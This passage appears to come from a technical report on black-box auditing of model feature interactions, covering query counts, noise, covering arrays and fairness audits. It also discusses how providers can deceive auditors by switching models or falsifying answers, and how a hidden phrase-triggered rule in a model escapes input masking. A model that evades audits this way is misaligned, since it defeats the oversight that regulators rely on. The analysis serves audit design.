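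With few masks, the correction can add more error than it removes. For interactions of k ≥ 2 features, Thies and colleagues prove that the variance of the weighted average is at most on the order of

$$\frac{n^{k-1}}{m}\,\max_S|f(S)|^2,$$

where m is the number of masks. When ProxySHAP corrects the trees, the residual takes the place of f. For 100 sentences and 5,315 masks, the typical error of the correction is then about 0.14 times the largest residual for pairs and 1.4 times for triples, with constants dropped. Correcting the triples could therefore add an error larger than any of the trees' mistakes. This calculation is only a guide, because the theorem assumes fresh masks, while ProxySHAP uses the same ones to fit the trees and to correct them.

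Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features. For larger inputs, they advise using it only if m is much larger than n^(k−1). In their experiments on medium-sized inputs, this required more than 10,000 masks. In the running example, n^(k−1) is 10,000 for triples, so an auditor with about 5,000 queries should leave the triples uncorrected.

### Results on 54 datasets

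Thies and colleagues tested ProxySHAP on 54 datasets of tables, images, text, graphs and image–text pairs, usually with 30 inputs from each. Its estimated scores had lower squared errors than those of ProxySPEX, previously the best method with few queries, and KernelSHAP-IQ, previously the best with many. The difference was often several orders of magnitude. ProxySHAP also worked on inputs with more than 1,000 features.

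A much simpler proxy, an ordinary linear regression on AND terms up to a chosen size, sometimes did as well or better. So the conflict that Erginbas and colleagues describe doesn't prevent such a regression from working on small problems. The regression becomes impractical for long documents because it needs one coefficient per candidate set. For sets of up to two sentences in a 100-sentence document, it would have 5,051 coefficients to estimate from about as many answers.

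Another experiment used 200 captioned images with about 60 to 72 features each and between 1,000 and 100,000 calls to CLIP. Without the correction, ProxySHAP gave better explanations than ProxySPEX and the regression method previously used for this task. Adding the correction made it take about ten times as long and didn't improve the explanations.

The comparison may favor tree proxies because many of the audited models were themselves boosted trees. A tree proxy has the right form to imitate such a model, but a language model may not be as easy to imitate. Thies and colleagues acknowledge this problem but report that ProxySHAP kept its advantage on models that aren't trees, including transformers for text and images, graph neural networks, and synthetic functions made of random AND terms.

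These tests only partly remove the concern. Measuring the error requires the true scores, which the researchers calculated by trying every mask when inputs had at most 25 features. For larger tables, they audited tree models, from which they could obtain the true scores. They didn't have them for CLIP, so they measured how the output changed as they added or removed features in order of importance. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how accurate ProxySHAP's scores would be for a language model reading 100 sentences.

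## How noise and restricted outputs raise the query count

Most of the query counts so far are for queries that return the exact value of f. In late 2026, several leading commercial models return only text when they reason before answering, and the text can change when an auditor repeats a query. The auditor then needs more queries, hundreds of times more for some designs.

### What commercial interfaces return

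According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can't request log-probabilities from a GPT-6 model that reasons before answering. They also can't set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. They can turn reasoning off for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. The auditor can't read the reasoning because the interface returns it only in encrypted form, according to OpenAI's *Create a model response*.

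Claude Fable 5.1 also reasons by default, and Anthropic's *Migration guide* states that developers can't turn this off. The amount of reasoning varies between requests, so hiding sentences may also change how much the model reasons. The interface rejects prefilling, in which a developer writes the start of the answer and the model continues it. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* states that the temperature must stay at 1 on Amazon's cloud service, so an auditor can't ask for the most likely answer every time.

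Even where log-probabilities are available, they cover only the tokens the model generates and some alternatives to each. If a masked input leads to a different answer, the auditor can look up the original answer's probability only if that answer is a single word among the listed alternatives. True-or-false questions are therefore the safest choice. Forcing the answer into a fixed format may cause problems, since a developer reported in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a post on OpenAI's forum, that those older models returned no log-probabilities for answers in a JSON schema. An audit with reasoning turned off describes only that setting, since the model may use the document differently when it reasons.

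Identical calls can give different results even at temperature 0. Servers process several customers' requests together, and the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The resulting rounding differences are occasionally large enough to change a token. An auditor can estimate the typical size of the total variation to within about 5 percent by sending 20 masks ten times each.

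### Estimating a probability from text

When a model reasons first, the probability of an answer is an average over all the reasoning it might produce:

$$P(\text{answer}\mid S)=\sum_{r}P(r\mid S)\,P(\text{answer}\mid S,r),$$

where S is the set of sentences kept and r is one possible chain of reasoning. A log-probability for the final answer would reveal only the last factor, for one r. That factor is often close to 0 or 1, because the reasoning has usually settled the answer.

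The auditor can instead repeat the query and count how often the original answer appears. To estimate a probability p to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence, the number of calls must be at least

$$\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{0.05^2},$$

which is 385 when p = 0.5 and 139 when p = 0.9. Estimating p this precisely for all 31,488 SPEX masks could take about 12 million calls.

Sampling random answers can still be more informative than always getting the most likely one. In the three-sentence example from the first section, the log-odds of the right answer are 4 with only sentence 1 and 12 with all three. The right answer is the most likely one in both cases, so an auditor who always got the most likely answer would miss the joint effect. At temperature 1, the model answers wrongly 1.8 percent of the time with sentence 1 alone, but about six times in a million with all three. With sentence 1 alone,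 166 calls give a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one wrong answer.

Sampling also limits the choice of value function. If all the calls for a mask return the same answer, as they must when there is only one call, the estimated log-odds are infinite. Auditors who average the answers therefore measure effects on the probability scale, where two sentences with purely additive effects on the log-odds can appear to interact. Fitting a logistic regression to the individual answers avoids this because it estimates effects on the log-odds directly.

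### How errors grow in AND terms and shrink in parity terms

If each answer has an independent error with variance σ², the errors add up in a Möbius coefficient, so the coefficient of a set of d features has an error variance of 2^d σ². In a Fourier coefficient estimated from m masks, the errors average out and contribute only σ²/m to the error variance.

For sampled text, σ² is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. To measure the Möbius coefficient of three sentences with a typical error of 0.05, the auditor has to reduce the variance from 8 × 0.25 = 2 to 0.0025. This takes 800 calls for each of the eight masks, or 6,400 in total. The total grows as 4^d for d sentences, reaching 102,400 for five and about 105 million for ten.

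Parity terms let the auditor use the same calls to estimate every triple in the document, whereas the direct method needs separate calls for each one. But they don't reduce the number of calls needed to measure a single AND weight. Suppose the auditor sends 6,400 random masks once each and records every answer as +½ or −½. Each Fourier coefficient then has a typical error of at most 0.5/√6,400, or about 0.006. An AND of three sentences with weight w has Fourier coefficients of size w/8, so the auditor has to multiply by 8 to get the weight, which brings the error back to 0.05.

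### New masks usually beat repeated ones

An auditor with a budget of B calls can send B masks once each, or fewer masks r times each. If V is the variance of f between random masks, the error variance of an averaged Fourier coefficient is at most about

$$\frac{V+\sigma^2/r}{B/r}=\frac{rV+\sigma^2}{B}.$$

Repeating queries reduces the random error per mask, but it leaves fewer masks to average out the effects of the other sentences. The expression is therefore smallest at r = 1.

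Suppose the probability of the original answer averages 0.5 across masks, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Then V = 0.04 and σ² averages 0.21. With 5,000 calls, the typical error of a coefficient is 0.007 with one call per mask and 0.011 with ten. With 385 calls per mask, the same total covers only 13 masks, and the error rises to 0.056. A lasso fit removes some of the variation due to other sentences, but it also needs many different masks to tell the candidate terms apart.

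Repeating a query is useful when the auditor wants the value of f for one particular mask, such as the complete document, or wants to test an explanation. In this example, even an explanation that predicted every probability perfectly would have an R² of only 0.04/0.25 = 0.16 against single answers, because the rest of their variation is random. If the auditor sends each test mask twice, the covariance between the two answers estimates V without the random variation.

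### The fewest noisy queries

Lei You (2026), in *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems*, derives a lower bound for audits with random errors. The auditor has to decide whether an effect is zero or γ, and each answer has a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. If the probabilities of a false alarm and of a miss may add up to at most 2δ, the number of queries r must satisfy

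$$r\ \ge\ \frac{2\sigma^2}{\gamma^2}\ln\frac{1}{4\delta}.$$

The proof shows that the two error probabilities add up to at least ½ exp(−rγ²/2σ²). Choosing queries adaptively doesn't help, because every query gives equally good evidence.

For example, when σ = 0.5, γ = 0.1 and the combined error is 10 percent (so δ = 0.05), the lower bound is 81 queries, but the best possible test needs 271. An effect half as large requires four times as many queries.

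The proof concerns a different kind of audit, which tests whether a model does anything that a mixture of other models couldn't reproduce. But the same argument applies to an auditor who knows every interaction except one of weight γ. No mask can change the average answer by more than γ, so the auditor can't avoid the bound by choosing better masks. The paper also gives a method that comes close to the bound by repeating a few well-chosen queries. This works because the auditor already knows which terms to estimate.

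Finding unknown interactions takes more queries. In the running example, identifying 50 equal interactions among 166,751 candidates takes 653 bits. Suppose the probability of the original answer is 0.3 for half the masks and 0.7 for the rest, which gives the same standard deviation of 0.2. By the formula used earlier for wrong answers, each sampled answer carries at most 0.12 bits, so the auditor needs at least about 5,500 calls. If the auditor instead gets log-probabilities with random errors a tenth as large as the variation in f, each carries at most ½ log₂ 101, or 3.3 bits, and the minimum is 197 calls, compared with 116 for exact answers.

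### Which designs tolerate noise

Kang and colleagues proved that a robust version of the Sparse Möbius Transform still needs only on the order of sd log n queries under noise. It uses two sets of group tests, one to check whether a sum contains a single interaction and the other to identify that interaction. The proof assumes that the interactions are randomly placed and all equally strong, although Kang and colleagues say that a minimum strength is enough in practice.

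The guarantee is weaker than it looks for sampled answers because it assumes a fixed amount of noise in each sum of coefficients, not in each answer. This noise was meant to represent a real model's many tiny coefficients. With five groups of sentences, one of the sums adds and subtracts 32 answers, so its error variance is 32 times that of a single answer. The number of sums has to grow in proportion to s, and the largest error variance grows with it. To keep that variance constant, the auditor would have to repeat each query a number of times proportional to s, which the formula leaves out.

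SPEX has no such theorem, but its parity terms reduce the effect of noise. With b = 8, each sum averages 256 answers, which cuts the typical error by a factor of 16. The experiments provide little evidence about sampled text, however. Kang and colleagues mostly used open models, for which they could calculate f directly. Their GPT-4o mini study relied on the model's score for the answer "true", which an auditor can't get from GPT-6 Astra.

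Erginbas and colleagues designed FASMT for exact answers, but an auditor could still try it by repeating each query until a sum is clearly different from zero.

The table gives rough estimates of the calls each approach would need in the running example, assuming that 350 parity terms of equal size produce all the variation in f. With sampled text and a standard deviation of 0.2 in f, each term is about 0.011, which corresponds to an AND weight of about 0.09. The calls listed for SPEX and FASMT are enough to find at least about four fifths of the interactions, if no effects cancel.

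| Approach | Log-probabilities with small errors | Sampled text |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical minimum | 197 | 5,500 |
| FASMT with repeated queries | 1,828 | 570,000 |
| SPEX | 31,488 | 504,000 |
| Averages over random masks | 36,000 | 220,000 |

FASMT needs the fewest calls when errors are small, because two calls per query are enough. With sampled text it needs about 620 calls per query and loses this advantage. SPEX can use a larger b instead of repeating queries. Raising b from 8 to 12 gives it 16 times as many masks, which also spreads the interactions over more sums. Random masks need the fewest calls with sampled text, but the total is still 220,000, more than most audits could make. An auditor who can only sample text can therefore expect to find only the few strongest interactions, unless they use a shorter list of features.

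### Refusals and answers from another model

Some errors depend on which sentences the auditor hides, so averaging doesn't remove them. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes refuse to answer. OpenAI's response format marks a refusal as a separate type of content. Anthropic screens requests to some models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, with programs called safety classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a refusal arrives as a normal response with a label that gives the reason for stopping, so a script that checks only for error messages would count the refusal as a changed answer.

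Masking can cause refusals that the complete document wouldn't. Suppose sentence A gives the lethal dose of a drug, and sentence B explains that the text comes from a hospital's guide to treating overdoses. A classifier might accept the document but refuse any version that keeps A and hides B. If the auditor records refusals as 0, the measured function becomes

$$f\cdot(1-x_A+x_Ax_B),$$

where each x is 1 if the mask keeps that sentence. Every interaction can then appear in three versions: alone, with A added, and with both A and B added. The 50 interactions of up to three sentences can become 150 interactions of up to five.

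Dropping the refused queries leaves no masks that keep A without B, so the auditor can't tell an effect of A alone from a joint effect of A and B. SPEX can't drop any queries, because each answer contributes to all 256 sums for its version of the masks. It is better to treat refusal as a second value function, with yes-or-no outputs, and look for the sentences that trigger it. The auditor can then keep a sentence like B in every query and audit the rest of the document.

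The model may also respond to a masked document with a clarifying question instead of an answer. OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to do this when more information could change the result. Telling the model to choose one of a few fixed answers, including "cannot tell", should reduce this.

Automatic fallback is harder to notice than a refusal because the auditor still gets an ordinary answer. Anthropic lets developers send a refused request to another Claude model. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, supports this and lets users list up to three fallback models. Its documentation gives Claude Opus 4.8 as the only permitted fallback for Claude Fable 5. With fallback on, some answers in an audit of Fable 5 would come from Opus 4.8, and differences between the two models could look like interactions among the sentences that triggered the classifier.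 An auditor should turn fallback off and record which model produced each answer.

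## Checking the result and what a negative finding rules out

An audit may report false interactions and miss real ones. Four checks catch many of these errors, and they range from using no new queries to running a second full audit. The query counts below are for the running example and assume log-probabilities with small errors.

### Predicting the answers to new masks

The auditor first computes R² on random masks that weren't used in the fit. With 1,000 new masks, an R² of 0.8 has a typical error of about 0.01, compared with 0.04 for the pilot's 100 held-out masks. Masks used to choose settings, such as tree depth, don't count as new.

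A low score means the explanation leaves out much of what drives the output, or the answers vary at random. A negative score means the explanation predicts worse than guessing the average every time. Butler and colleagues mention that SHAP can score below zero on this test. SHAP's attributions have to add up to the total effect of the complete input, but they don't have to predict well when half of the input is missing.

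R² describes the list as a whole, so even a score of 0.95 says little about any one interaction on it.

### Removing the most important features

The auditor next hides the r sentences whose removal should change the output most, according to the explanation, and compares the actual change with the predicted one. Choosing the sentences takes computation but no queries. Measuring the actual change takes two queries, one with the sentences hidden and one with the complete document.

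The auditor also needs a comparison, because hiding any five sentences may change the output a little. Hiding 19 random sets of five sentences, one set at a time, takes 19 more queries. If the chosen set changes the output more than all 19 do, the probability that a randomly chosen set would do the same is at most 1 in 20. Kang and colleagues divide the change by the size of the original output. The plain difference is safer, because the log-probability is close to zero when the model is almost certain of its answer, and dividing by it makes even a small change look very large.

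If the output hardly moves, the explanation may have named the wrong sentences, or other sentences may supply the same information. A large change shows that the sentences matter, but not that they interact. To test a reported triple, the auditor keeps the rest of the document and tries all eight ways of keeping or hiding the three sentences. The joint effect is

$$\sum_{T\subseteq\{1,2,3\}}(-1)^{|T|}\,f(\text{document without }T),$$

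which should match the value that the explanation gives for the same sum. Ten triples take at most 71 queries, since they share the complete document. An auditor who can only sample text needs thousands of calls for each triple.

### Repeating the analysis

A second run with new random masks takes as many queries as the first, up to 5,315 for ProxySPEX or 31,488 for SPEX. The auditor then counts the interactions that both runs found. Suppose each run finds 40 interactions, and 32 of them are the same. The second run found 80 percent of the first run's list, so it probably found about 80 percent of all interactions of this kind, which suggests a total of about 50. The true number is likely to be higher, because both runs find strong interactions more easily than weak ones.

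The auditor can run a version of this check without new queries by drawing random samples from the existing answers, fitting the proxy model to each sample, and recording how often each interaction appears. *Iterative random forest*, a method that biologists use to find interactions among genes, keeps only the interactions that pass a similar test. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* treats stable output as a basic requirement and gives SPEX no credit for the tier that includes it. Resampling doesn't work for SPEX because SPEX needs complete groupings.

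Poor agreement between two runs usually means there were too few masks or too much noise. Good agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because two runs that miss the same interactions will still agree.

### Planting a known interaction

The auditor can measure how often the method misses an interaction by adding a known one to the recorded answers. The auditor picks three sentences at random, adds a fixed amount, such as 0.5, to every answer whose mask kept all three, and repeats the analysis. This takes no new queries if the masks were random or fixed in advance. After 100 such trials with different triples and amounts, the auditor knows roughly how strong an interaction has to be for the method to find it. FASMT requires new queries for each trial, because the altered answers lead to different masks.

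Altering the recorded answers tests the search but not the masking. For a more complete test, the auditor adds two sentences to the document itself. In a loan file, these could be "The Leeds office handles this file" and "The Leeds office rejects all applications". Four queries show whether the pair has a joint effect on the model's decision. A full audit of the longer document, which takes about 5,400 queries with ProxySPEX, then shows whether the method finds that effect.

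If the method misses most planted interactions of a given strength, its failure to report others of that strength is little evidence that the model has none. If it finds nearly all of them, a negative result still applies only to interactions like the planted ones, so a test with planted triples doesn't show whether the method would find interactions among ten features.

Human labels are a weaker substitute for planted interactions. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026), which shares an author with SPEX, criticizes comparing SPEX's interactions with HotpotQA's labels. It describes the labels as "a flat set of words", which doesn't fit the logical structure of an interaction. According to Kang and colleagues, the labels mark sentences rather than words, but the objection still holds, because a list of three sentences doesn't show whether the answer needs all three together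 or each contributes separately.

The review cites a heart disease study as an example of stronger evidence. The researchers mixed the gene interactions that the method ranked highly with mid-ranked and random ones, and biologists judged them without knowing which were which. Laboratory experiments later confirmed four of the five effects the method suggested. An auditor could use the same kind of blind review, asking reviewers both which sentences matter and how they combine.

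### An interaction that passes every check unseen

Suppose five sentences each add 1 to the output, and ten others add 1 only when all ten are present. A random mask that keeps half the document keeps all ten with probability 1/1,024, so this joint effect adds

$$\frac{1}{1{,}024}\times\frac{1{,}023}{1{,}024}\approx 0.001$$

to the variance. The five separate effects contribute 1.25. An explanation that leaves out the joint effect therefore has an R² of about 0.999. In a test with 1,000 masks, there is a 38 percent chance that none of them keeps all ten sentences.

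The other checks don't reveal the missed interaction. Removing the five separate sentences listed in the explanation lowers the output as predicted, a second run misses the same interaction, and the method easily finds planted triples. But the explanation predicts an output of 5 for the complete document, and the model returns 6.

That mismatch is the easiest warning sign, and it takes one query. The auditor can strengthen it with masks that hide fewer sentences. If a mask keeps each sentence with probability 2^(−1/10), or about 93 percent, all ten sentences remain half the time. On such masks, the R² of the same explanation falls from 0.999 to about 0.11. A hundred of these queries can expose the problem, and they cause little missingness bias. Another 100 queries, each hiding one sentence, identify the ten, since hiding any of them lowers the output by an amount that the explanation didn't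 predict.

The best share of sentences for a mask to keep depends on the size of the interaction. It is about 79 percent for an interaction among three sentences and 98 percent for one among thirty, so the auditor should try several shares. When ten sentences repeat the same fact, the masks should keep only about 7 percent.

Neither trick works for a mixed pattern, such as an effect that needs five particular sentences present and five others missing. Whatever share of the sentences the audit keeps, the chance that a random query has this pattern is at most 1 in 1,024.

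### Masks that contain every pattern

To rule out such patterns, the auditor needs a set of masks that includes every combination of kept and hidden sentences for every choice of k sentences. Software testers call this a *covering array* of strength k, and theorists call it a universal set. Testers use covering arrays to try every combination of values for any few settings without trying every combination for all of them. *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) cites evidence that most software errors involve only a few settings.

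If some pattern on at most k sentences changes the output whenever it occurs, at least one mask in a covering array will show the change. An auditor who already has an explanation can compare the model's answers with the explanation's predictions. If the difference is negligible on every mask, the explanation hasn't missed any single pattern of up to k sentences with a noticeable effect.

A random half-mask contains a given pattern with probability 2^(−k), and there are 2^k·C(n, k) patterns in all. The expected number of patterns missing from N random masks falls below 1 when

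$$N>\frac{\ln\!\big(2^k\binom{n}{k}\big)}{-\ln(1-2^{-k})},$$

which for fixed k grows in proportion to log n and contains a factor of about 2^k. For k = 3 and n = 100, this is 106 masks. Sarkar and Colbourn (2016), in *Upper bounds on the size of covering arrays*, improve on it by sending slightly fewer random masks and then adding one mask for each pattern still missing. Their formula gives these totals:

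| k | 100 sentences | 1,000 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97 | 149 |
| 5 | about 600 | about 970 |
| 10 | about 32,200 | about 56,200 |

Better arrays exist for small k. For k = 3, Lawrence and colleagues describe a way to double the number of sentences an array covers by giving each sentence a partner. The auditor repeats the existing masks with every partner treated the same way as its original, then adds a few masks in which every partner gets the opposite treatment. Starting from 16 masks for 14 sentences, repeated doubling gives 23 masks for 28 sentences, 31 for 56 and 40 for 112, so 40 masks are enough for the running example.

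A large k requires many masks under any construction, because even the minimum number grows exponentially with k. *Partial Covering Arrays* (Sarkar, Colbourn and colleagues, 2016) shows how many fewer masks an auditor needs if a few sets can be left without full coverage. Covering every pattern on 99 percent of the sets of ten takes about 11,100 masks, regardless of the document's length.

An audit with random half-masks usually gets some coverage without extra queries. With 128 masks, there is at least a 95 percent chance that every pattern appears on every set of three sentences out of 100. The 5,315 masks of a large ProxySPEX audit almost certainly contain every pattern on every set of seven.

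These guarantees cover only one missed pattern at a time, because two missed effects of opposite sign can cancel on the masks that would have revealed them. To rule out every combination of effects that each involve up to three sentences, the auditor would still need 166,751 queries, one for each candidate set.

### Finding the responsible combination

A covering array can show that something is wrong without showing which sentences are responsible. With four sentences and k = 3, the eight masks that keep an even number of sentences contain every pattern on any three. Suppose a loan model rejects the complete file and approves the other seven versions. Each of the four possible triples is fully present only in the complete file, so any of them could have caused the rejection.

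*Locating arrays* avoid this by making sure that no two patterns appear in exactly the same set of masks. Akhtar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable level-wise screening experiments using locating arrays*, give an example with four settings in which a covering array with nine tests leaves three possible explanations for one unusual result, while a locating array with 13 tests separates them. They also note that a covering array of strength k + 1 can locate a single pattern on k features.

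For 12 sentences, Lawrence and colleagues print a covering array of strength 4 with 24 masks, which can therefore locate one triple. Suppose the model rejects only three of the 24 versions:

| Mask | Sentences kept |
|---|---|
| 15 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 11, 12 |
| 16 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 |
| 24 | all 12 |

Only sentences 1, 2 and 3 have the same status in all three rejected masks, so any pattern behind the rejections must lie within them. No two of them are enough to cause a rejection. For example, the model approves masks 13, 14 and 23, which keep sentences 1 and 2 but not 3. The cause must be the triple {1, 2, 3}. The audit found this with 24 of the 4,096 possible queries.

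For 100 sentences, Sarkar and Colbourn's formula gives about 250 masks for strength 4, so locating one triple takes about six times as many queries as detecting it. That is still far fewer than a full audit needs, but the method assumes that only one pattern is responsible. Arrays that locate several patterns at once are hard to build. *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2023) describes what its authors believe are the first non-trivial ones for two patterns. The running example has 50 interactions, so an auditor would use a locating array only to identify one interaction that an otherwise good explanation has missed.

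The audit is also vulnerable to wrong answers. If noise turned the rejection of mask 16 into an approval, 20 different triples would each fit all but one of the answers. Seidel, Colbourn and Syrotiuk (2019), in *Robustness of Recovery in Locating Array-Based Screening Experiments*, note that recovery is perfect without noise but that real systems are noisy. A more robust design makes any two patterns differ in several masks, but needs a larger array. The auditor can also repeat the few masks that produced unusual answers and those that nearly match them.

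### One input and the model in general

Every mask of a document is a version of that document with parts missing. If the model has a hidden rule that responds to a particular phrase, and the phrase isn't in the document, none of the 2^100 masks can activate the rule. An auditor could try all of them and get an R² of 1 without ever activating it.

To look for such a rule, the auditor has to send the phrase. The auditor could add 50 suspicious phrases to the document and treat each as a feature that the mask can keep or hide. A covering array then tests them in combination with each other and with the original sentences. But this tests only the phrases the auditor thought of, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^15 three-token phrases.

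The same limit applies to ordinary interactions. Kang and colleagues call their explanations "sample-specific". An audit of one loan file may show that postcode and income don't interact in that file, but a claim about the model's decisions in general needs a random sample of files like those the model handles in practice. If the interaction is absent from 299 sampled files, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that it occurs in fewer than 1 percent of all such files. At 5,315 queries per file, checking 299 files takes about 1.6 million queries.

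Testing one named interaction takes far fewer queries than the full search. To check whether postcode and income have a joint effect with the rest of the file in place, the auditor needs four queries per file, or 1,196 for 299 files. The full search can also miss interactions. If it finds only 80 percent of the planted ones, the auditor needs 373 clean files instead of 299 to make the same claim.

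## When the provider can change its answers or its model

The query counts so far assume that the auditor measures one fixed function and that the provider answers honestly. A provider under investigation may have reasons to change its answers or its model. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's Ad Library, a search tool that helps regulators find fraudulent advertisements. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the keywords that Japanese regulators used, ran the same searches and deleted the ads that the regulators would have found.

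Most of the theory about providers that change their answers or their model concerns fairness audits. The auditor estimates one number, the *demographic parity gap*, which is the share of one group that a model approves minus the share of another.

### Estimates that survive a later change of model

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, consider a company that answers truthfully during the audit and then switches to another model. The company must stand by the answers it gave, because the auditor can repeat those queries, but it can change everything else. Let 𝓗 be the set of models the company might use, h* the audited model, Q the set of queried inputs and μ(h) the gap of model h. An estimate μ̂ is *ε-manipulation-proof* if

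$$\max_{h\in\mathcal H,\ h(Q)=h^*(Q)}|\mu(h)-\hat\mu|\le\varepsilon.$$

In other words, the estimate stays within ε of the truth for every model that agrees with the answers already given.

Estimating the gap in approval rates between two groups can take many more queries if the estimate has to hold after the company changes its model. In a version of Yan and Zhang's example, the model always rejects one group, and the other group has 1,000 applicants whom the company could approve in any combination. An auditor can estimate the second group's approval rate to within 0.25 with 95 percent confidence from about 16 random queries. But the company could then reverse its decisions on the other 984 applicants. To stay within 0.25 whatever the company does with the rest, the auditor has to query at least 500 applicants.

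Knowing what kind of model the company uses can reduce this number. If the company approves everyone above one of 1,000 possible income cutoffs, a binary search finds the cutoff in ten queries, and no other cutoff fits all ten answers. The auditor can stop earlier if the remaining cutoffs all give nearly the same gap. Yan and Zhang generalize this into an optimal strategy. If V is the set of models that fit the answers so far, the number of further queries needed in the worst case is

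$$\text{Cost}(V)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the gaps in } V \text{ differ by at most } 2\varepsilon,\\ 1+\min_x\max_y \text{Cost}(V_{x,y}) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where V_{x,y} contains the models in V that give answer y to query x. No deterministic method can guarantee success with fewer queries. But even approximating this cost closely is computationally intractable under standard assumptions, so Yan and Zhang also give a practical randomized algorithm that needs somewhat more queries.

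If only the current model matters, estimating the gap to within ε by random sampling takes on the order of 1/ε² queries, however complex the model is. For an error of at most 0.05 with 95 percent confidence, that is about 1,540 queries. For linear classifiers, which add up weighted features, the auditor can sometimes use fewer queries by searching for the weights. Yan and Zhang prove that when the n features of such a classifier are normally distributed, the minimum number of queries is on the order of min(n, 1/ε²), ignoring logarithmic factors.

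A lower bound also holds for more flexible models. The *VC dimension* v of a class of models is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. If v is at least 1,600 and ε is at most 1/40, then for any method limited to on the order of min(v, 1/ε²) queries, there is some model and population for which the method has an error greater than ε with probability above 1/8. Random sampling is therefore close to optimal when v is large.

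### Models that can fit any answers

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, examine the extreme case in which 𝓗 contains every possible labeling of the inputs. An answer about one applicant then gives no information about any other. They prove that the gaps still open to the company span a range of width

$$2-(\text{share of group 1 queried}+\text{share of group 2 queried}).$$

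With 500 applicants in each group, querying 100 from each leaves a range of 1.6, out of a maximum of 2. Narrowing the range to 0.1 takes 950 of the 1,000 possible queries. The formula depends only on how many applicants the auditor queries in each group, so no adaptive strategy does better than choosing applicants at random.

The result also applies when an auditor doesn't know what kind of model the provider uses, because every labeling is then possible. Auditors of commercial language models usually don't know this.

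Godinot and colleagues tested four types of model on three tabular datasets, with audits that covered 10 percent of the data. The range of possible gaps widened as the models became more flexible, and on two datasets it came close to 2. The most accurate settings usually left the company little room for manipulation, but a dishonest company could choose others. In ten of the twelve combinations of model type and dataset, the most manipulable settings reduced accuracy by less than 1 percent. Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators need more than black-box access. They didn't test language models, which are far more flexible than the ones they tested.

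### Several groups and some false answers

*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) describes an audit that finds where a model treats groups differently without reconstructing the model. In each comparison, the auditor submits data for one person from each group, and the provider reveals only how the decisions differ.

The number of comparisons depends on two properties of the possible models. The *star number* A is the size of the largest collection of comparisons in which, for each one, some model departs from a reference model on that comparison alone. An auditor who skips one of them could miss that difference. The *Daniely–Shwartz dimension* D plays a similar role to the VC dimension when there are more than two possible answers. For a small fixed chance of failure, Ajarra and Basu prove lower and upper bounds on the order of

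$$\max\{D,\min(A,1/\varepsilon)\}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \min\{A,D/\varepsilon\},$$

with logarithmic factors omitted from the upper bound. Here ε is the share of all comparisons that the auditor may predict wrongly. For A = 200, D = 10 and ε = 0.01, the two expressions are 100 and 200.

Ajarra and Basu also consider a provider that falsifies each answer with probability at most p, where p is below one half. The auditor replaces each comparison with R similar ones and takes the most common answer. If the original audit needs N comparisons, it is enough to use

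$$R=\left\lceil\frac{2}{(1-2\beta)^2}\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}\right\rceil,$$

where δ is the allowed chance of failure and β, which must be below one half, is the chance that a similar comparison has a different true answer or gets a false one. For N = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and perfectly matched comparisons, R is 34 when p = 0.1 and 530 when p = 0.4. In a test with a linear model on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, setting p to 0.4 raised the error in the estimated gap only from 0.019 to 0.021.

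The limit on p is a strong assumption for an interaction audit. If a provider recognizes masked inputs, it could falsify every answer to them, and repeating the queries would only confirm the false answers.

### Explanations supplied by the provider

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) examines how far a provider's own explanations can reduce the number of queries. The auditor tests whether one feature, such as postcode, ever changes the decision. Without explanations, the auditor can send random pairs of inputs that differ only in postcode. If 5 percent of all such pairs get different decisions, a sample of 59 pairs has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of these.

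For a linear classifier, a single query is enough to show which features have weight if the provider returns a *counterfactual*, the nearest input with the opposite decision. The change from the original input to the counterfactual is always proportional to the weights. Suppose the model approves an applicant when twice their income minus their debt exceeds a threshold. The counterfactual changes income and debt in the ratio 2 to −1 and leaves the postcode unchanged, which proves that the postcode has no weight.

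Other explanations help less. An anchor, here a region around the input where the decision stays the same, may not reduce the number of queries at all in the worst case, although typical anchors more than halved it on an income dataset. For decision trees, the provider can return the sequence of questions that led to the decision. The number of queries can still grow in proportion to the size of the tree, but Yadav and colleagues needed only 54 on average for a tree with 1,030 nodes that predicted credit defaults, compared with 905 for random testing.

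These savings disappear if the auditor has to check the explanations. By their formula, verifying an anchor's stated accuracy to within 0.05 takes about 740 queries, so an auditor who expects the provider to lie should use the 59 random pairs instead. Confirming that a counterfactual gets the opposite decision takes one query, but confirming that no closer input also gets it can be computationally hard. If the provider answers every query from a different model, the auditor can't detect this from the answers alone.

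An auditor could still use a provider's explanation as a list of interactions to test. If the provider named 50 interactions, each among three sentences, testing them with the rest of the document in place would take at most 351 queries. Finding interactions that the provider left out would require a full audit.

### What carries over to interactions

The low query counts of fairness audits mostly don't carry over to interaction audits. A fairness gap is one average, and random sampling can estimate it without identifying the features behind it. An interaction audit has to choose among a huge number of possible lists of interactions, so the earlier lower bounds still apply. The low counts do carry over when the auditor wants only one number, such as the average joint effect of postcode and income across many loan files.

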